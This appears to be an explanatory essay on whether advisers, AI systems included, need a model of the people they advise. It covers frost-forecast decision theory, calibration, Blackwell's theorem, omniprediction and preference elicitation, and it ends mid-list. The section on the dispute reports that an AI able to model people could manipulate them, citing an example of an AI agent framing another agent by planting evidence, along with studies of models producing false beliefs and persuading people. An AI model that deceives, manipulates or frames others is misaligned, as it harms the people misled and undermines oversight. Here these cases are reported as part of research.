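# Does useful advice require a model of the person being advised?

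## What an adviser can know about the person it advises

Advice is information or a recommendation that an adviser gives to a decision-maker, the person who has a choice to make. The adviser may be a doctor, a weather service, a friend or an AI system such as a chatbot.

Advisers differ in how much they take the decision-maker into account. A frost warning on the radio is the same for every fruit grower in the district. This is impersonal analysis, output that does not depend on who asks. An agronomist who has visited one farm for twenty years words her warning to suit the farmer, because she knows what he grows, how much he owes the bank and which warnings he tends to ignore. She draws on what computer scientists call a user model, a representation of a decision-maker's beliefs, wants or likely reactions. In an AI system, the user model may be a written profile or may exist only implicitly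 in the system's internal states. Personalization means using information about the individual to change the content, framing or style of advice.

Personalized advice seems more useful than general advice, but it depends on knowledge of the person that a salesman or a swindler also wants. It therefore matters how much of that knowledge each part of an adviser's job requires.

### The parts of a decision

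Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has a standard way of taking a choice apart, which goes back to Leonard Savage's work of 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, states of the world are the features of a situation that the decision-maker cannot control and may be unsure about, such as whether it will rain. Outcomes are the good or bad things that happen to her in the end. An act fixes which outcome she gets in each state: a walk without an umbrella is very pleasant if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. Her beliefs concern the states, and take the form of a probability P(s) for each state s. Her desires concern the outcomes, and take the form of a number u, the utility, for each outcome. The expected utility of an act a is the sum over all states

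U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(outcome of a in s)

and a rational decision-maker, on this theory, prefers the act with the highest total.

For example, a grower must decide tonight whether to protect an orchard from frost, perhaps by running sprinklers. Protection costs 2,000, and a frost on an unprotected orchard costs 10,000.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Do not protect | −10,000 | 0 |

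If the chance of frost is p, leaving the orchard unprotected costs 10,000 × p on average, while protecting it always costs 2,000. Protecting it is therefore cheaper on average when p exceeds 0.2. On average, it saves 1,000 when p is 0.3 and loses 1,000 when p is 0.1.

The example assumes that protection always works, and that the grower cares only about the average sum of money and makes a single decision. But *Value of Weather Information* (Stewart, Katz and Murphy, 1984) found that orchardists in the Yakima Valley of Washington State also use temperature and dew-point readings that arrive after the forecast, and decide repeatedly through a frost night whether to protect their crops.

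The value of a forecast also varies with the person who gets it. In *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976) simulated the grower's decision under different assumptions about prior information and the utility function. They valued the US Weather Service's frost forecasts at $5.39 per acre per day, averaged over the season, compared with $191.39 for a completely ignorant decision-maker.

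### Forecasts, explanations and recommendations

On a night when frost is possible, an adviser can give a grower a forecast ("the chance of frost is 30%"), an explanation ("on still, clear nights cold air drains into low ground, so your hollow gets colder than the weather station") or a recommendation ("run the sprinklers"). People usually mix these in conversation, but they require different things of the adviser.

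The forecast is about states only. Its accuracy does not depend on who reads it, so an adviser can produce a calibrated forecast, one whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen, without knowing anything about its readers. The grower then has to apply the forecast to their own crop. *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, a chapter from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes this division of work in the United States until the late 1980s. Government meteorologists forecast the minimum temperature at a few key stations, without needing to know where each crop was planted. Growers developed their own corrections, subtracting perhaps 0.5 °C for a crop in a low spot. Some estimated the correction by fitting regression equations to data from past nights.

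An explanation is true or false regardless of the audience, but its usefulness depends on what the audience already believes. Explaining how cold air drains helps a grower who wrongly thinks that a hollow shelters his trees, but not one who already understands it. An adviser who does not suspect the costly mistake may never offer the explanation.

A recommendation depends on what the person values as well as on the state of the world. An adviser who tells a grower to protect his crop when the chance of damage is 0.3 has assumed something about the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent, whether or not he has asked the grower. A recommendation broadcast to a whole district is therefore based on an imagined grower, and it suits real growers to the extent that they resemble him.

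### Five levels of knowledge

The adviser's knowledge of the grower can run from none at all to a detailed forecast of his behaviour.

| What the adviser knows about | Frost example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The adviser has weather data only |
| What the person states | The grower enters his costs and says that the orchard lies in a hollow |
| How the average reader behaves | Records of many growers show that most ignore forecasts below, say, 0.4 |
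| What this individual believes and wants | This grower puts the chance at 0.05 after two false alarms, and cannot afford to lose the crop |
| How this individual will react to each possible message | This grower ignores percentages but acts on hearing that his neighbour is protecting |

A calculator that takes in the grower's costs gives him a tailored answer, but this is still impersonal analysis because anyone who entered the same figures would get the same answer. Records of the average reader amount to a population-level model, which is a user model fitted to data from many people and not adjusted to the individual. A leaflet relies on such a model if its writers tested it on a thousand growers and reworded it until most of them understood it, even though every grower receives the same leaflet.

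Inferring a person's beliefs and wants from their behaviour is hard, because the same behaviour can fit several states of mind. Suppose the grower hears a forecast of 0.3 and leaves the sprinklers off. He may distrust the forecast and think the real chance is below 0.2. Or he may accept the 0.3 but expect to lose less than about 6,700, which would make leaving them off the right choice. One night's choice is far too little to show which explanation is correct. Savage proved that a person's preferences can reveal both their probabilities and their utilities, provided the preferences satisfy his axioms and cover a very rich set of acts, including some nobody could perform.

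Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, gives a similar case from care work. An assistive robot notices that an elderly user hesitates and does not mention her medication. She may believe she has already taken it, may have forgotten it, or may be avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that the system keep all these hypotheses open, attach a confidence to each, and ask her. The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial.

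### Where theory of mind comes in

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and to use them to predict or change what others do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out that she had simply recognized a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it.

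That simpler account has persisted, and it is relevant to advice. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk describe how an animal could sort others' behaviour into categories such as "threat display", learn what usually follows, and adjust its own behaviour without any notion of a mental state. A population-level model of growers can work in the same way. An adviser can use the finding that most growers ignore forecasts below 0.4 without knowing why they do.

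Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, distinguish predicting what someone will do from knowing how to change it. Harold wants lunch from a food truck that he saw in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north by reasoning from his belief and his desire, or from a rule of thumb that he goes to the last place he saw the truck. Now suppose that she wants him to find the truck, and that he uses the south door only when he is heading for the south lot. His use of that door reliably predicts where he is going, but urging him through it would achieve nothing, because he would walk out and turn north. Grace has to know that a false belief is causing his behaviour and change that belief, for example by telling him to look out of the south window.

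*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links cues about a person's mental state to behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding during an interaction to work out how to change what the other person thinks or does.

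Only two of the five levels clearly call for theory of mind: knowing what this individual believes and wants, and knowing how he will react to each possible message. Even at these levels, an adviser can learn from repeated reactions instead of understanding the person. Ho and colleagues point out that Grace may come to use a turn of phrase more often because Harold smiles at it, without any model of his mind. Similarly, software can keep whichever wording a customer clicked on last time without modelling the customer's mind. A causal model of the person's mind is most useful in new situations, where the adviser has no past reactions to go on.

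Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that most authors are sceptical, and cites work by Ullman in which models failed standard tasks after trivial changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many such errors come from gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag, rather than from a failure to represent beliefs.

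A large file on someone does not guarantee knowledge of the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, had the resulting "digital twin" answer new surveys, and compared its answers with the person's own across 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, 0.734 for a model given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The full file helped more in telling people apart, but the correlation between twin and human answers was still weak, at 0.20 compared with 0.145 for demographics alone.

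In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models predict Facebook users' answers to a personality questionnaire from their posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, which often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with extreme traits. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that richer histories can improve predictions about an individual. Still, a system that seems tailored to its user may in practice be using a population-level model with some demographic adjustments.

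An adviser can predict how a person will react to a message without choosing the message to produce that reaction. Gena's framework formally separates the two steps, with one function that updates the hypotheses about the user and another that uses them to select an action. An adviser that knows the grower copies his neighbour may still give him the plain forecast, or it may mention the neighbour because that will get him to run the sprinklers.

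### The dispute

One argument for modeling the person being advised is that people often ignore or misuse advice that takes no account of them. An accurate forecast doesn't help a grower who takes a 0.3 chance of frost to mean "probably no frost" and leaves his orchard unprotected, when he should act on anything above 0.2. People allow for this without thinking in ordinary conversation. As *Understanding Large Language Models* puts it, speakers tailor their words to what they believe their listeners know. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) expect the ability to bring about particular beliefs in others to be essential for AI assistants and for teaching. Their example is an assistant that highlights the latest flight data so that its user realizes a friend's plane will probably be late.

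The other side holds that a system which understands people well enough to advise them also understands them well enough to steer them. An example from Ho and colleagues illustrates this, though they did not intend it to. Grace wants Harold to find the truck but does not want their officemate Luke to hear of it, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that only Harold would want one. Her lie is kindly meant, but she relies on the same model of Harold that she used when she pointed him to the window. Slater and colleagues also acknowledge the danger: an AI agent that had misbehaved could frame another agent by making incriminating information easy to find and suppressing evidence to the contrary. Some researchers conclude that the safest advisers would be AI systems that analyse the world and do not model their readers.

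Slater and colleagues also measured this ability by asking six models and a group of human participants to produce specified beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the humans. All the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones; for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign, but it is a modest one. The human participants had the same difficulty, and producing a false belief is more work because the planner has to keep the character from seeing the truth, so more capable models may close the gap.

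Neither side's argument applies to all five levels. The danger of steering is hardly a reason to stop a grower from entering his own costs, and the misreading of "0.3" may be so common that a population-level model is enough to catch it. Steering also doesn't always require knowledge of the individual. Moore and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model could persuade people while showing no evidence of planning theory of mind, so lacking a model of the individual doesn't make an adviser harmless. The real disagreement is about whether knowing what this individual believes and wants, and how he will react, improves advice enough to justify what else an adviser could do with that knowledge.

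## What a forecast can do for people it knows nothing about

The best argument for impersonal analysis is that one good probability estimate is useful to people who want quite different things. Mathematicians have been proving versions of this claim since 1951, and they now know a good deal about how accurate the estimate must be before a stranger can rely on it and how much data that accuracy requires.

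### One forecast and two growers

Meteorologists use the term "cost-loss problem" for the choice between paying for protection and risking a loss. If protection costs C and a frost without it would cost L, protection is worth paying for when the chance of frost exceeds C/L. For the grower, C/L is 2,000/10,000, or 0.2.

His neighbour has the same crop to lose but must hire a wind machine, so protection costs him 4,000 and his threshold is 0.4. Tonight the chance of frost is 30%, so doing nothing would cost either man 3,000 on average. That is more than the 2,000 the grower would spend on protection but less than the neighbour's 4,000, so only the grower should protect his orchard.

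No single recommendation suits both the grower and the neighbour. "Protect tonight" would cost the neighbour an extra 1,000 on average, and "no need to protect" would cost the grower the same. If the forecaster instead says "the chance of frost is 30%", each of them can make the right choice, and the forecaster doesn't need to know C or L.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights. Each evening a weather service forecasts either "cold" or "mild". It forecasts "cold" before 90% of frosty nights and 20% of frost-free nights. A local radio station repeats the forecast, but its announcer swaps "cold" and "mild" a quarter of the time. The station therefore broadcasts "cold" before 70% of frosty nights and 35% of frost-free nights.

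A grower should put the chance of frost at 66% when the weather service forecasts "cold" and at 5% when it forecasts "mild". The grower with the threshold of 0.2 protects only after "cold". Averaged over all nights, protection on 41% of them costs him 820 and unprotected frost on 3% costs him 300, for a total of 1,120. The table gives the average nightly cost for him, his neighbour, and a third grower whose protection is so cheap that he always uses it.

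| Cost of protection | No signal | Radio | Weather service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,810 | 1,120 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,720 | 1,940 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The weather service is at least as good as the radio for all three. Blackwell proved that this holds for every rational decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his result as three equivalent conditions: one signal is a noisy copy of another; every strategy available with the noisy signal is also available with the clear one; and every decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability likes the clear signal at least as well, in any decision problem.

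Half of the proof is easy, because anyone who hears the weather service could imitate the radio by swapping the words at random, so they can't be worse off than the radio's listeners. Conversely, and more surprisingly, if everyone likes one signal at least as well as another, whatever their values and prior beliefs, the second must be a noisy copy of the first.

The theorem does not rank two signals when neither is a noisy copy of the other, which is often the case. For example, one alarm might sound before every frost but also on half of the frost-free nights, while another never sounds falsely but misses half of the frosts. The grower's costs would average 1,300 a night with the first alarm and 1,800 with the second. His neighbour, for whom false alarms cost more, would average 2,600 with the first and 2,100 with the second. A district that can afford only one alarm therefore has to know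 something about its growers' costs, but it doesn't need to know how they think.

### Why a calibrated forecast is safe to act on

Blackwell's decision-makers know how often each word comes before a frost. Few people know this about their weather service, but they do not need to if its forecasts are calibrated, because the stated chance of frost then matches how often frost follows that forecast.

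If a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of frost on each of 100 nights, frost comes on 30 of them. The grower would spend 200,000 by protecting on all 100 nights and lose 300,000 by protecting on none. His neighbour would spend 400,000 or lose 300,000. If the forecast is their only information, neither can do better than to treat 30% as the true chance. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the general rule that, for every loss function (a way of assigning a loss to each pair of action and outcome), taking a calibrated forecast at face value does at least as well on average as using it in any other way.

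Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If frost comes on 30% of nights in a district, a forecaster who announces 30% every night is perfectly calibrated but gives the grower no way to tell riskier nights from safer ones. Calibration also holds only on average. If a fifth of the orchards lie in hollows, a district forecast of 30% may combine a 50% chance in the hollows with 25% elsewhere. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires the forecast to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as orchards in hollows or orchards near water. To meet it, the forecaster has to know more about the land, but not what the growers believe or want.

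### Forecasting for unknown values

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how badly an error can hurt someone whose values the forecaster does not know. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) studied a forecaster who gives a probability each day to an agent with an unknown utility function. They measured the agent's regret, which is how much worse the agent does by trusting the forecasts than by using the event's long-run frequency as the forecast every day.

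Forecasters commonly grade themselves by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a good Brier score does not guarantee good results for everyone who relies on the forecasts. In a frost version of their counterexample, frost comes on half of the nights, and a forecaster who announces only 0% or 100% is right on 80% of them. His Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 he would get by always announcing 50%. But a grower who pays 1,000 a night for protection and loses 10,000 in each unprotected frost would do better to ignore him and protect every night, which costs 100,000 over 100 nights. Following the forecasts costs the grower 150,000, of which 50,000 is for protection and 100,000 is from ten missed frosts. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that every bounded score of this kind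 has a similar flaw, because each in effect grades the forecasts for one sort of user.

Their remedy is to grade the forecasts for all users at once. The U-calibration error of a series of forecasts is the largest regret that any agent with utilities between −1 and 1 could suffer. It is at most four times the ordinary calibration error, so a well-calibrated forecaster cannot do much harm to anyone who trusts the forecasts. There are infinitely many such agents, but for yes-or-no events, checking only those who choose between two actions at some threshold, as the growers do, gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

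U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration. Over T days, no method can guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than T^0.528, but Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected U-calibration error grows only as √T. That is the best possible rate, even for a forecaster who knows the agent's utility function in advance. But the benchmark is weak, because people are guaranteed only to do about as well as they would by relying on the long-run frequency.

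Forecasts are harder to calibrate when there are many possible outcomes. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) give the example of a company that sells predictions about skin lesions to hospitals with different treatments and priorities. The predictions are fully calibrated if, among all patients given the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs as often as the list predicts. The data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

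Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed decision calibration, which requires only that errors in the probabilities not affect the decisions people base on them. A hospital with a given loss function can calculate the average loss its decisions would lead to if the predictions were right. The predictions are decision-calibrated if this equals the actual average loss for every loss function in a chosen family and every decision rule that is best under some member of the family. Each hospital then knows what loss to expect, and it would not do better by following the rule that suits a hospital with different priorities.

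The family can include every possible loss function over a limited number of actions. The data needed then grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a way of dividing the predictions among the actions that exposes a large average error, then corrects that error. Zhao and colleagues tested it on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, with 500 randomly generated loss functions. The algorithm shrank the gap between expected and real losses but improved the decisions only slightly. The guarantee applies to a hospital that treats many patients, not to any individual patient.

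*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the case for this weaker standard. It considers a cautious decision-maker who prepares for the worst pattern of outcomes that the forecaster's promise allows. Under most partial kinds of calibration, this person should adjust the forecast before acting on it, but under decision calibration they should take it at face value.

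### One predictor for every loss

Omniprediction replaces the long-run frequency with a more demanding benchmark. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that machine-learning systems usually learn to minimize one loss function and may discard information that another user needs. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the answer and the outcome, with frost coded as 1 and no frost as 0. The best answer is then 0 whenever the chance of frost is below one half. A system trained this way would answer "no frost" on a night with a 30% chance of frost, which is useless to the grower with a threshold of 0.2.

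An omnipredictor keeps the information that all these users need. Fix a family of loss functions and a class of rival rules that map the facts of a case, x, directly to an action. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the family and every rival c,

average of ℓ(k(f(x)), y) ≤ average of ℓ(c(x), y) + ε

where y is the outcome, ε is a small tolerance, and k is a simple function that turns the prediction into the best action for someone with loss ℓ. So someone who takes the general-purpose prediction and applies their own values does almost as well as they would with the best rival rule chosen specially for them.

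Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor has this property, called omniprediction, for a broad family of convex losses, in which the penalty rises at least proportionally as the action moves away from the best one. They also showed that multicalibration does not guarantee omniprediction for non-convex losses. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) proved that multicalibration requires more data than omniprediction does, and designed an algorithm that achieves omniprediction without multicalibration.

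Later work has shown that a forecaster who doesn't know the user's values can need little extra data. According to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), for yes-or-no outcomes and a widely used class of statistical models, about 1/ε² training examples are enough for a whole family of losses, where ε is the tolerance. A forecaster who knew the one loss that mattered would need about as many. In an earlier result for k outcomes, the number of examples included a factor of about 1/ε^(4k+2), which is 10^14 for three outcomes and a tolerance of 0.1. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, reduced the requirement to the order of 1/ε² for any fixed number of outcomes, under a condition on how the input data are distributed.

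Bateni and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited data, one single-index model is enough to make an omnipredictor for yes-or-no outcomes. A single-index model weights the facts of a case, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability. Earlier work had combined on the order of 1/ε² such models into one omnipredictor.

Users also need a way to check that a forecaster has kept such a promise. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures of calibration error that bound the harm to any decision-maker and that users can estimate from a small sample of past forecasts.

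A forecaster's ignorance of what people want is therefore a weak objection to impersonal forecasts. But each of these theorems assumes that someone has already decided what to forecast, and most also assume that the decision-maker has no other information and reads the number correctly.

### Which fact to report

A forecaster could report the chance of frost, the lowest temperature, when it will come, the dew point, the wind or many other facts. Suppose one grower's buds die at −2 °C and another's at −4 °C. "A 30% chance of frost" does not give either grower the probability that his buds will die. A full set of probabilities for the night's lowest temperature would help both, and by Blackwell's theorem it could leave neither worse off. It still would not help a third grower who wants to know whether the wind will be light enough for spraying.

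Reporting everything soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and serving every conceivable decision would require a probability for each combination. More detail can also make a forecast harder to understand and use. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* describes this trade-off and warns that users may disregard or misinterpret what they cannot follow.

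Somebody therefore has to choose what to report, and that choice depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. A grower who asks a question makes the choice himself, and an AI system that answers only factual questions can leave it to him. A broadcaster has to guess which decisions are common among listeners, which takes some knowledge of the population but none of any individual. Neither method helps a grower who doesn't know that the dew point matters and so never asks about it.

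### What the reader already knows

The grower's neighbour also has his own eyes. He goes out at dusk and comes back either calm or worried. Suppose that the forecast is always 30% or 50%, and that the four combinations of forecast and mood are equally common. Frost then comes this often:

| Forecast | Neighbour is calm | Neighbour is worried |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |

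The forecast is perfectly calibrated, since each row averages to the stated figure. The pattern looks odd, but it could arise if he worries on the 30% nights when he sees a clear sky that the forecasters did not expect. On the 50% nights, he would worry because of a bitter wind, even though the wind stirs warmer air into the orchard and keeps the frost off.

With a threshold of 0.4, he ought to protect when he is worried and the forecast is 30%, but not when he is equally worried and the forecast is 50%. Hardly anyone would think of doing that. If he sensibly becomes more cautious as either the forecast or his own worry rises, he will pay at least 3,250 a night on average, compared with 3,125 under the ideal rule.

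Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that such cases exist for a broad class of utility functions, even when the AI's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The missing property, which they call human alignment, is that the true probability should not fall when the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise. The forecaster can achieve this through multicalibration, using past cases to calibrate the forecast separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the neighbour would report his mood and receive one of the four figures in the table. The forecaster needs to know how confident he is, which he can state, but doesn't need to know why.

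The same authors looked for this effect in existing data on 471 Americans who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes with advice from an AI. The advice improved people's judgements in all four tasks. People with advice outperformed the AI on its own only in the cities task, where the AI's confidence was also best aligned with theirs. The four tasks differ in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

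*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) followed it with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups, the AI was equally well calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards participants saw so that their own impressions fitted the AI's figures well or badly. Among people whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. When the researchers used earlier players' stated confidence to recalibrate the AI's figures for a further group, the gain was only about two points. Private information can therefore make a good forecast less useful, and recalibration has so far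 recovered little of the loss.

### How people hear "30%"

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. The possible answers were that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose it, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, where the most common answer was 30% of the time.

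These misreadings had little effect on what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who understood the forecast as meteorologists do, 54% among those who thought it referred to time, and 51% among those who thought it referred to the region.

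A misreading that changes the size of the risk does more damage. Suppose the grower halves every risk he hears. He treats a 30% chance as 15%, which is below his threshold of 20%, and leaves the sprinklers off. His expected loss is 3,000, when running them would have cost 2,000. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the guarantee does not apply because he does not take the forecast at face value. His habit costs him money whenever the stated chance is between 20% and 40%, but outside that range he still makes the right choice.

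Replacing the number with a word would probably make things worse. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that readers in Scotland took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%, and that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less.

Better wording may help people the forecaster knows nothing about. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to explain that a 30% chance of rain means rain follows on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this forecast, though they did not test it. When the chance of frost is 30%, a bulletin could also include the sentence "Protect your crop if protection would cost you less than 30% of what a frost would." The grower's figure is 20% and his neighbour's is 40%, so the same sentence would correctly lead the grower to protect his crop and his neighbour not to.

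Writers still have to test such sentences on readers, because a device that seems clear to experts can mislead other people. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes focus groups in which non-specialists saw a table that used plus and minus signs to show which way each source of uncertainty pushed the result, and thought the signs cancelled each other out. A model of readers in general is enough to catch such mistakes. Telling the grower "60%" would also get him to run his sprinklers, but it would be false and would require a model of him in particular.

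Even with the clearest bulletin, some growers will do nothing on a night with a 30% risk. Some of them misjudge the risk and need help, while others, like the neighbour, are right to do nothing. The forecaster could begin to tell them apart by asking what protection costs them.

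## Finding out what the person wants

If an adviser knows what frost protection costs a grower and how much he would lose in a frost, it can turn a 30% chance of frost into a recommendation. It can get facts like these in three ways.

| How the adviser learns | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person states it | The grower's own figures for protection and loss | A threshold, here 0.2 | He has no figure to give |
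| The adviser asks | Answers to questions that the adviser chose | The missing facts that affect the recommendation | The adviser asks too little, or asks the wrong thing |
| The adviser infers it | A record of the nights when he protected his crop | A guess at what he wants and how he reasons | Several guesses fit the same record |

### Preferences that people have not yet formed

Using a form to find out two sums of money requires no model of the grower's mind, but it works only if he knows the answers. He can look up his water bill, but he may have no settled view on how much risk of a ruinous year he would accept in return for lower average costs, and filling in a form won't help him decide.

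*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people form many of their preferences during a conversation with an adviser. It borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features. A shopper can say what she wants in a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She can judge an "experience" feature only after seeing examples, and a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, only after an explanation.

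In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. Examples then enabled people to state a preference in 85% of cases, and explanations did so in 75%. The study was small, but participants needed help with different features, so an adviser cannot fully plan the help in advance.

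### Do AI systems ask useful questions?

A question is useful if the answer could change the recommendation. When there is a 30% chance of frost, whether a grower should protect his crop depends on the cost of protection. When the chance is 2%, hardly any answer would make protection worthwhile, so the adviser shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't ask for information it could look up.

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can distinguish what they can look up from what they need to ask the user. They gave seven models a simulated phone, a history of 3,051 actions by its fictional owner, and 130 incomplete requests. For example, "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant's name, which the agent can find in past bookings, and the time and party size, which only the owner knows.

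Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 92% of the required operations but got every detail right in only 48% of the tasks. It met 76% of the requirements it could infer from the history, compared with 51% of those it had to ask about. Its questions covered only 44% of the details only the owner could supply. Across the seven models, 60% to 77% of the requests for information were for something new and necessary. Telling the models to clarify before acting raised the success rate, but they also asked more needless questions.

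Models do worse when the user has not formed a preference. Saracay and colleagues built simulated shoppers who could express a preference only after the conversation had given them what they needed to form it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% when it had up to five turns to discover them. None of the five models tested explained a technical feature without being asked.

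Giving two of the models the shoppers' past ratings and purchases did not significantly improve their results. Replacing the models' sketchy product descriptions with complete ones that were the same for every shopper raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%. This result is partly built into the simulation, because the shoppers form many preferences as soon as an example mentions the feature. Still, it suggests that an adviser can sometimes learn more about a person by telling them more about the options.

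Training can improve the questions a model asks. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) removed answers from user profiles one at a time and trained a model to ask questions that would recover them. They report that the model became significantly better at drawing out preferences.

Questions also affect how carefully people read the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one.

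People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent 55 seconds reviewing each of its answers, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

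Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted people's preferences better and people also accepted more of the correct ones. But a grower who has just told an adviser about his costs may be less likely to notice that the adviser has used the forecast for the wrong valley.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal wants

Instead of asking people what they want, an adviser could watch what they do, as online shops already do. But clicks are poor evidence of what people want, because people also click to explore and compare. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, try to address this by reconstructing which alternatives a shopper could see and keeping several possible explanations of each choice. Like Savage's proof, their method assumes that people choose rationally, given what they believe.

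Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals when the observer does not know how rational the person is. Suppose that a grower protects his crop whenever the forecast is above 40% and never when it is below. Either of these descriptions would explain it:

| What he wants | How he reasons |
|---|---|
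| He would mind losing the crop five times as much as paying for protection | He halves every risk he hears |
| He is more tolerant of risk, and would mind the loss only two and a half times as much | He reads the forecast correctly |

Both descriptions predict the same choice at every forecast, so another thousand nights of records would not show which is correct. Yet they call for different advice. On a night with a 30% chance of frost, the man should protect his crop if he misreads the risk, but not if he tolerates it.

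Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A "planner" p represents the person's reasoning, including its errors. It turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in each situation. The observer sees π and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

1. Assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. Nothing is left to learn from watching.
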